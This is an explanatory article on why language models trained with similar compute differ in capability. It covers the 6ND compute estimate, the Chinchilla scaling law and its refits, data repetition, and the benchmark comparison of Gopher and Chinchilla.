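# Why AI models trained with similar compute can differ widely in capability

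## What training compute counts and what it leaves out

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. Researchers, forecasters and lawmakers use training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, because models trained with far more of it have usually been better. But developers can use the same total in very different ways. One may train a huge model on a modest amount of text, while another trains a small model on a vast amount of carefully chosen text, and the two models can differ widely in ability.

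### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The web text that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

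A model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and "model size" means how many it has. Training starts with random parameter values. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that came next, calculates which way to adjust each parameter, changes them all slightly, and repeats the process with more text. Developers call the first long stage, on general text, pretraining. Post-training is all the training after that, such as training to follow instructions or solve problems with checkable answers.

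Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average it over a large body of text. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, while guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. No model reaches zero, because text is not fully predictable.

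Users care more about how well a model performs tasks than about its loss. Benchmarks measure task performance with a fixed set of questions or problems and a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are less smooth than loss, partly because guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test, and they depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions. DeepMind's model Gopher, which *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced, scored 29.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, when the testers gave it no examples. When they placed ten answered questions in front, it scored 43.7% with the same parameters and training compute.

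### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate of training compute is a short product:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. Kaplan and colleagues derived the formula for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication. To pass one token forward through the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token.

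Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains why this takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The computer calculates one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the intermediate values passed between layers, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations per token, which brings the total to 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run.

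The rule leaves out some terms, mainly the one for attention, the step that compares each token with the others in its context. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, attention increases the compute of the forward pass by a fraction of roughly n/(12d), where n is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, which gives 1.4%. At the same width and a context of 128,000 tokens, the increase would be 87%, so the rule suits training on short contexts.

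*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the sizes and token counts of three widely discussed models: GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that the paper introduces.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP | Other published totals, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
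| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.46, 5.76 and 6.31 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.88 × 10²³ | 5.63 × 10²³ |

For GPT-3 the discrepancy is rounding, since OpenAI used 174.6 billion parameters in its own calculation. For Gopher, the highest figure, 6.31 × 10²³, comes from *Scaling Language Models* and includes repeated work. To save memory, the training run discarded intermediate values from the forward pass and recomputed them for the backward pass. Hoffmann and colleagues got 5.76 × 10²³ for the same run by adding up the operations in each layer, including attention. Their fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND for six smaller models, but 1.14 times for Gopher. Part of the reason may be the amount of text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives Gopher 325 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, which raises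 6ND to the 5.46 × 10²³ in the table. It also gives Chinchilla 1.34 trillion tokens, hence the 5.63 × 10²³. The Gopher figures still don't fully agree, because DeepMind said the repeated work added a third, which would raise the 6ND figure of 5.04 × 10²³ to 6.7 × 10²³, not 6.31 × 10²³.

Papers also differ in how they count N, the number of parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. This hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest model for which Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule, with 73 million parameters, about a third of the total falls outside Kaplan and colleagues' formula. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the omission as a source of systematic bias for small models, which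 is a problem because researchers fit their scaling formulas on small models.

When a developer keeps N and D secret, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI models, and its method notes, *Estimation*, apply this calculation to an OpenAI image model. Training took roughly 2,500 days of chip time at a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, which comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at an assumed 30% utilisation. Even an estimate that Epoch AI grades "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction. When the hardware is secret too, the group sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, and it warns against using those entries to study how scores depend on compute.

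*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) said that researchers never measure these operations directly but estimate them in widely different ways. Software can now count operations as a program executes them. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, counts them this way but leaves out normalisation and parameter updates.

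### Models that use only part of themselves

GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla are dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The other experts require no arithmetic for that token, so the N in 6ND has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token.

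The compute estimate for a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on whether one counts only the active parameters or all of them. Trinity Large, an open model of this type, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *ÜberWeb* (2026) multiplies the 13 billion active parameters by 17 trillion training tokens and by six to get 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about 31 times too much. Epoch AI also counts only active experts. A dense model with 13 billion parameters trained on the same text would therefore have the same FLOP count as Trinity Large, but about a thirtieth of the parameters for storing information. The number of training tokens per parameter also differs, at about 1,300 for active parameters and a little over 40 for all parameters.

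### Why people infer capability from compute

People use compute to estimate capability partly because they can count it in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer often knows its budget before training starts, from the number of chips it has and how long it can keep them. Benchmarks, by contrast, require a trained model. The other reason is that more compute predictably lowers loss within one recipe, meaning one architecture, one kind of text and one training method. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, across eight orders of magnitude, as long as each budget goes to a model of the best size. Ten times the compute then lowers loss by about 11%. But in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of such scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method all vary from study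 to study, and that each can change the resulting law.

### What a FLOP count omits

The estimate 6ND doesn't show how compute was split between parameters (N) and tokens (D), because halving one and doubling the other leaves the total unchanged. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is within 20% of GPT-3's total, though Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters and was trained on 120 times as much text. Chinchilla also had fewer parameters and more training text than Gopher, by a smaller margin, and it outscored Gopher on a wide range of tests.

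Training compute also leaves out the quality of the text. A token of spam adds 6N FLOP to the total, the same as a token from a good textbook. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a compressed approximation of its training data's distribution. On that view, extra compute brings the model closer to the distribution, and the choice of text determines which distribution the model approximates.

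Training on a repeated token takes the same 6N FLOPs as training on a new one. Muennighoff, Rush and Barak (2025) found in some 400 training runs that up to four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as fresh text at equal compute. With further repetition, added compute eventually stopped helping. Repetition matters more than it used to because compute is outgrowing the supply of good text, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They also note that the best-known scaling law, Chinchilla, assumes that no token repeats.

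Published compute totals often cover only pretraining. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) left out later fine-tuning because it was hard to estimate and only a small fraction of the total, which was reasonable for the models of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours the ones that score well, has to be counted differently. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N for each token the model writes, 2N for computing that token's probability under a reference model, and 6N for the update. The total is 10N per token, or 8N without the reference model, so reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining.

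A model can also benefit from compute that its training total leaves out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should count compute under the EU's AI Act. A developer that uses a model to generate private training text must count the compute for every sample, even if it keeps only 10 of 100. But in distillation, where a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, it does not have to count the stronger model's own training. It may also leave out evaluations, which take little compute (Gopher's came to less than 1% of its training compute). The Commission exempts exploratory research and failed experiments too, on the ground that they improve the model only through what people learned from them. That last exemption is a sensible accounting rule, but those lessons are a large part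 of why one training recipe beats another, and the compute used to learn them does not appear in the better recipe's total.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model after training. Generating each token takes a forward pass of about 2N FLOP, so a thousand-token answer from a model like GPT-3 takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and some 900 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run. Using more compute at this stage can improve results. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe the simplest method, sampling many answers to one problem. The chance that at least one is right rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of samples. Developers and customers are putting more resources into running models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

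### Comparing models at equal compute

Two models are compute-matched when their training took about the same number of FLOP, and each comparison should state how large the difference is. Hoffmann and colleagues describe Chinchilla as using Gopher's budget. Under the 6ND estimate, which multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher. Replacing the Gopher estimate with Hoffmann and colleagues' own count reduces the difference to 2% more, and using the original Gopher paper's count makes it 7% less. These discrepancies are small compared with the capability differences under study. With Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent, 17% more compute would lower loss by less than 1%.

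Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, it is natural to express an improvement in compute instead of in loss. A compute multiplier is the number of times less compute one recipe needs than another to reach the same result. If one recipe reaches some loss with 10²² FLOP and a second reaches it with a quarter of that, the second has a multiplier of four. Small differences in loss correspond to large multipliers. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a recipe whose loss is 5% lower at equal compute has a multiplier of about 2.8.

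A multiplier depends on which result the researchers chose to match. Portes, Jennings and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs*, tested how well models found the right document for a query. A model with 125 million parameters and 1.5 trillion training tokens did as well as one with about 1.3 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. By 6ND, the small model used about six times as much compute, so the larger model's recipe has a multiplier of about six on this test. On a separate suite of 39 tasks, however, the same small model scored lower than a 3-billion-parameter model trained with slightly less compute. Those runs give no multiplier for the 39 tasks because the small model never matched the larger one's score, and it might not have done so with any amount of additional text.

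## What scaling laws predict about splitting a fixed compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). To find a good compromise, researchers train many smaller models, record each one's loss, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that gives loss as a function of N and D. They can then use it to calculate the best split for any budget and estimate how much compute a bad split wastes.

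### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, and the fit determines the constants E, A, B, α and β. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since a small model can't represent every pattern in language however long it trains. The text term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms add up to the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

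Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling N cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling D cuts the text term by 18%.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.052 and the text term 0.251, so the predicted loss is 1.993. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.937. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.031 to the predicted loss, but its extra text removes 0.088. The text term makes up about five sixths of Gopher's reducible loss, so the formula implies that Gopher was limited mainly by too little text.

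### Finding the best split

To find the lowest loss for a given C, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Only N can now vary. A larger N shrinks the size term and increases the text term, so the loss has a minimum somewhere in between, where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

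αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With compute fixed, raising N by 1% lowers D by about 1%. The size term then falls by about α percent and the text term rises by about β percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel. For Gopher, α times the size term is 0.018 and β times the text term is 0.070, so moving compute from parameters to text would have lowered its loss.

Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best N and D for any budget:

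N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published constants, the best model size grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of training text as C^0.55, where C is the compute budget. For Gopher's budget of 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, the formulas give 30 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.936.

If α and β are equal, the best number of parameters N and the best number of tokens D both grow as the square root of compute, so the best ratio D/N is the same at every budget. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the true value of both exponents is one third. The best ratio would then be (B/A)³, which depends only on the two coefficients.

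### What a bad split costs

Gopher's predicted loss is only 0.058 above the best for its compute budget, but its compute penalty is large. A split's compute penalty is the compute used divided by the compute a model with the best split would need to reach the same loss.

Gopher's reducible loss is 0.303. For a model with the same loss and the best split, the condition above divides this into a size term of 0.137 and a text term of 0.166. Solving A/N^α = 0.137 gives 16 billion parameters, and solving B/D^β = 0.166 gives 1.31 trillion tokens. Training that model takes 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher's penalty is 3.9 because it used 3.9 times as much compute.

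The published constants are questionable, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got noticeably different constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

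Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. One sign of this was an implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N_opt. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

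The table applies all three sets of constants to Gopher and to an extreme case in the other direction, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B has about this split, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, because Meta overtrained it to make it cheap to run.

| Constants | Model | Predicted loss | Cheapest model with the same loss | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
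| Published, rounded | Gopher | 1.993 | 16 billion parameters, 1.31 trillion tokens | 3.9 |
| Published, rounded | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 1.949 | 26 billion parameters, 2.31 trillion tokens | 2.0 |
| Original, unrounded | Gopher | 1.967 | 23 billion parameters, 1.19 trillion tokens | 3.1 |
| Original, unrounded | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 1.944 | 29 billion parameters, 1.64 trillion tokens | 2.5 |
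| Besiroglu refit | Gopher | 2.000 | 47 billion parameters, 0.89 trillion tokens | 2.0 |
| Besiroglu refit | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 2.022 | 34 billion parameters, 0.64 trillion tokens | 5.5 |

The published constants make Gopher's split the more wasteful one, and the refit makes the overtrained split much worse. The two fits also give opposite rankings of the two models by loss. The main reason is that the refit has a higher β, the exponent on the text term, so that term shrinks faster as text is added. By 15 trillion tokens, more text would reduce the loss only slightly, and nearly all of the small model's reducible loss comes from its size.

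The refit is the better guide because it fits the recovered data more closely and implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Their original constants imply about 70. But the refit is imprecise, with a standard error on B of 1,293, more than half the estimate. The runs behind every row of the table also used at most about 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is a thirtyfold extrapolation. Both splits probably wasted compute if low loss was the only aim, but whether the factor was two or five is much less certain.

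### Why small mistakes are cheap and large ones expensive

Near the best split, the gain from a larger model and the harm from less text almost cancel, so the loss barely changes. If x is the natural logarithm of N/N_opt, the reducible loss at fixed compute rises by a fraction of roughly αβx²/2. With the refit constants, the reducible loss is 3% higher for a model twice the best size for its budget and 36% higher for one ten times the best size.

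The blog Educating Silicon used the refit to estimate how much extra compute a model needs to reach a given loss when it is smaller or larger than the compute-optimal size. A model half the optimal size needs 26% more compute, and one a quarter of the optimal size needs about 4.5 times as much as the optimal model. The increase is smaller for models that are too large. A model twice the optimal size needs 15% more compute, and one five times the optimal size needs 81% more.

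The compute needed rises steeply for small models because the size term grows as N falls, so the text term must shrink to keep the loss at the target. At about 15% of the compute-optimal size, the size term alone equals the total allowed for both terms, and no amount of text is enough. Oversized models face a similar limit on text, because no model of any size can reach the target with less than about 14% of the compute-optimal model's tokens. Above that limit, however, adding parameters raises compute at most in proportion.

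Under the refit, Gopher was about six times the size of the cheapest model with its loss, and the 8-billion-parameter model was about a quarter of the size of its own. Hence penalties of 2.0 and 5.5. (Educating Silicon puts the figure for Llama 3 8B at 10 to 15, apparently because it compared the model's tokens per parameter with a column of its table that lists total tokens. Read correctly, the same table gives 4.6.)

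### How firm the predictions are

The estimate of the best split is more reliable than the estimates of the penalties, at least for Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model dimensions listed there. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. An error that added a constant to every model's parameter count, as a different way of counting embeddings might, would matter more because it would make the best ratio change with compute.

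Extrapolation is riskier. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ FLOP their refit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to each of four published sets of training runs, including Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the predicted compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that difference comes from fitting programs that stop before reaching the best fit. But in an example with artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

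The formula may also have the wrong form. It adds the size term to the text term, so the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two grids of training runs and found that growing the model and the text together lowered the loss by more than the additive formula predicts. The formula was accurate for balanced models but off by several percent where N and D were most lopsided, which is where one would use it to estimate how much a bad split raises the loss.

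Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The condition for the best split stays the same, because the split that minimises the sum also minimises the sum raised to a power. But the fitted constants change, so the best split does too. On the larger models that Videau and colleagues held back from their own grid, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, though on the other grid it hardly changed. At the compute of the largest current models, the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100. So 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable summary of one set of experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, likewise describes this ratio as an empirical calibration that does not follow cleanly from the fitted constants.

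### When text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that a model trains on each token only once. If a developer repeats text, a scaling law must include the number of unique tokens, U, as well as the total, D.

Muennighoff and his co-authors kept the original formula but counted repeated tokens at a discount that deepens with every pass, so in their version extra passes never do harm. In practice they can, because a model that sees the same passages too often starts to memorise them and gets worse at predicting new text. This is overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for it. In its simplest form, with R passes beyond the first, their law is:

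L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens still count in full towards D, but each extra pass adds a penalty, which is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. With a single pass, R is zero and the formula reduces to the original. A fuller version adds exponents to R, N and U, and when it is fitted, the penalty grows faster than proportionally with the number of passes.

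The new term changes the advice. Beyond a certain budget, the fuller law recommends a larger model and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, training the model that each law recommended:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Discounted repeats | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
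| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The winning model had about 0.7 training tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of 20, it would count as badly undertrained.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, made a more thorough change. The original formula predicts infinite loss as the text shrinks to nothing, although a model that has learned nothing can simply guess evenly among all tokens. They call the loss of that guess L₀ and keep every prediction between E and L₀:

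L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h stand for too few parameters, too little training, and too many parameters for the unique text. The last part doesn't depend on the number of passes, because Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss a model reaches during training rather than its final loss. Under their law, a fixed supply of text has a best model size even with unlimited compute, and models larger than that do worse. In 18 tests covering language, images and physics, they used their law and five other formulas to predict runs left out of the fit. Their law had the lowest typical error in 16 of the tests.

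Researchers still disagree about how quickly repetition becomes harmful. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about five passes when D/N was 20, and after about ten when it was 300. For 500 million unique tokens, they predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, beyond which more compute raises the loss within the range they studied. Lovelace and colleagues still saw improvement with a model over ten times as large and the same number of unique tokens, but their model was outside that range and they trained it differently.

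Training settings explain at least some of this. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the laws from Lovelace and colleagues and from Bryant and Liu are based on runs that kept settings such as weight decay fixed at every scale. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which limits memorisation. With 100 million unique tokens and fixed settings, the best predicted loss falls to 3.35 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rises with further compute. Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings to each model's size and number of passes, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The loss fell to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. Lovelace and colleagues had also found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their constant P by about 70%. The harm from repeating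 data therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and a better recipe can make extra compute useful when it would otherwise have been wasted.

The loss also depends on the order of the text, even when N, U, D and the number of passes are fixed. Chai and Xiong changed only the order and found that repeating each chunk several times in a row, instead of going through the whole collection repeatedly, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text.

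### One kind of text, and only its loss

The fitted constants depend on the training text and recipe, and they don't transfer well to other runs. Muennighoff and his co-authors took constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a public collection of web text, and applied them to their own C4 runs. Lovelace and colleagues found that these constants explained 71% of the variation in loss among the single-pass runs, while refitted constants explained 99%. The refit also reversed Muennighoff and his co-authors' advice to favour smaller models and more passes over the data.

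Like a FLOP count, the formula does not account for text quality. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on computer code, and both times the best N and D grew at roughly equal rates. That supports the rule for splitting compute but does not show which text produces the more capable model. The best split may depend on text quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that found that fewer tokens per parameter were optimal when the text was better.

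The formula is also limited to predicting loss. It predicts a loss for Chinchilla that is 0.057 lower than for Gopher, which means that Chinchilla should assign the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. That could come from slightly better predictions of common words or from much better predictions in text about chemistry, and these would affect an exam score very differently.

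## The Gopher and Chinchilla experiment and the undertrained models of 2020 to 2022

From 2020 to early 2022, developers put most of each increase in compute into larger models and almost none into more text. A published scaling law implied a similar split. In March 2022, DeepMind tested a different law by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

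### The advice to build larger models

The recommendation came from Kaplan and colleagues, who estimated that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. They summarised this as five times the parameters and twice the data for every tenfold increase in compute, which Hoffmann and colleagues later restated as 5.5 times and 1.8 times. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," because a large model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens than a small one. They therefore recommended training a very large model and stopping long before its loss levels off.

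Four of the largest models of the period all used about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP | Compute-optimal tokens for that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.7 trillion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | about 3.8 trillion |
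| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | about 11 trillion |

The last column follows the first of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the best split. Training a model of Gopher's size on that much text would have taken 17 times Gopher's compute, and training one with 520 billion parameters would have taken about 60 times. Nobody had that much compute, so the practical alternative was to build smaller models.

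Developers increased their training text even less than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. Megatron-Turing NLG took 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. By their scaling exponents, it should have had 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the text, but it had three times the parameters and 10% less text.

A shortage of text was not the reason at DeepMind, at least, because its MassiveText collection held about 2.35 trillion tokens and Gopher's training used only 12.8% of them. *Scaling Language Models* describes five smaller models in the same family, each also trained on 300 billion tokens. The 7.1-billion-parameter model therefore had 42 tokens per parameter, and the smallest, with 44 million parameters, had about 6,800. Because the amount of text was fixed, comparing these models shows the effect of adding parameters but not whether Gopher would have gained more from extra text.

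### How DeepMind estimated the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data, based on just over 400 training runs of models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters.

The first method used whole training curves. The researchers trained each model size in four runs of different planned lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and recorded how the loss fell as compute accumulated. For each of 1,500 compute budgets, they then identified the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had processed by that point. In the resulting fit, the best model size and number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is the compute budget.

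For the second method, they fixed the compute in advance, training models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget, larger models got fewer tokens. Loss fell as model size increased, reached a minimum, then rose again. They fitted a parabola to each budget's curve to find the best size, which grew as C^0.49. This method assumes only that each curve is roughly a parabola, so it doesn't need a formula for how loss depends on N and D.

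The third method was the loss formula from the previous section, which gave an exponent of 0.46 before the correction described there.

For Gopher's compute budget, the first method gave an optimal size of 67 billion parameters and the third gave 40 billion. DeepMind chose 70 billion, citing its data and hardware. A model with 40 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than all of MassiveText.

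Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law against the older one at a smaller scale, with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. The older law put the optimal size at 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs put it at 2.86 billion. They trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens instead of 35 billion, finished with the lower loss. Extending the older law from its prediction at 10²¹ FLOP to Gopher's budget gives nearly 500 billion parameters, about seven times Chinchilla's size.

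Chinchilla's training took about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets, so it was a real test of the extrapolation, but only one. DeepMind had two comparable runs at that scale, with 70 billion and 280 billion parameters, and none in between. They show that 70 billion was the better choice of the two, but a model with 40 or 100 billion parameters might have done better still.

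### Chinchilla's scores against Gopher's

The previous section's formula put Chinchilla's loss only 0.057 below Gopher's, or about 3%. The differences in test scores were much larger.

| Test | Task | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension, high school | 82.3% | 71.6% |
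| RACE-m | Reading comprehension, middle school | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a passage's last word | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| TriviaQA, five examples | Trivia from memory | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions, five examples | Search queries answered from memory | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| TruthfulQA, no examples | Questions that invite common errors | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.9% | 70.1% |
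| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| SIQA | Social situations | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 81.8% | 81.8% |

In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded that score more than a year early. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla scored as well with no worked examples as Gopher did with ten.

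Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven. It gained about 10 points in reading comprehension and trivia, but under 2 points on HellaSwag and SIQA, and it only tied on PIQA. Within MMLU, it gained 19 points on human sexuality and 18 on conceptual physics. It did better in 51 subjects, tied in two (machine learning and medical genetics) and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. In those four, both models scored below 45% on questions where guessing earns 25%. Some of the tests are also short; college mathematics has 100 questions, so Gopher's lead there was five answers. Chinchilla also did worse on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, including two that test logical argument and mathematical induction. These losses are only weak evidence that the extra text helped more with knowledge than with formal reasoning, because Chinchilla gained eight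 points in both elementary and high school mathematics.

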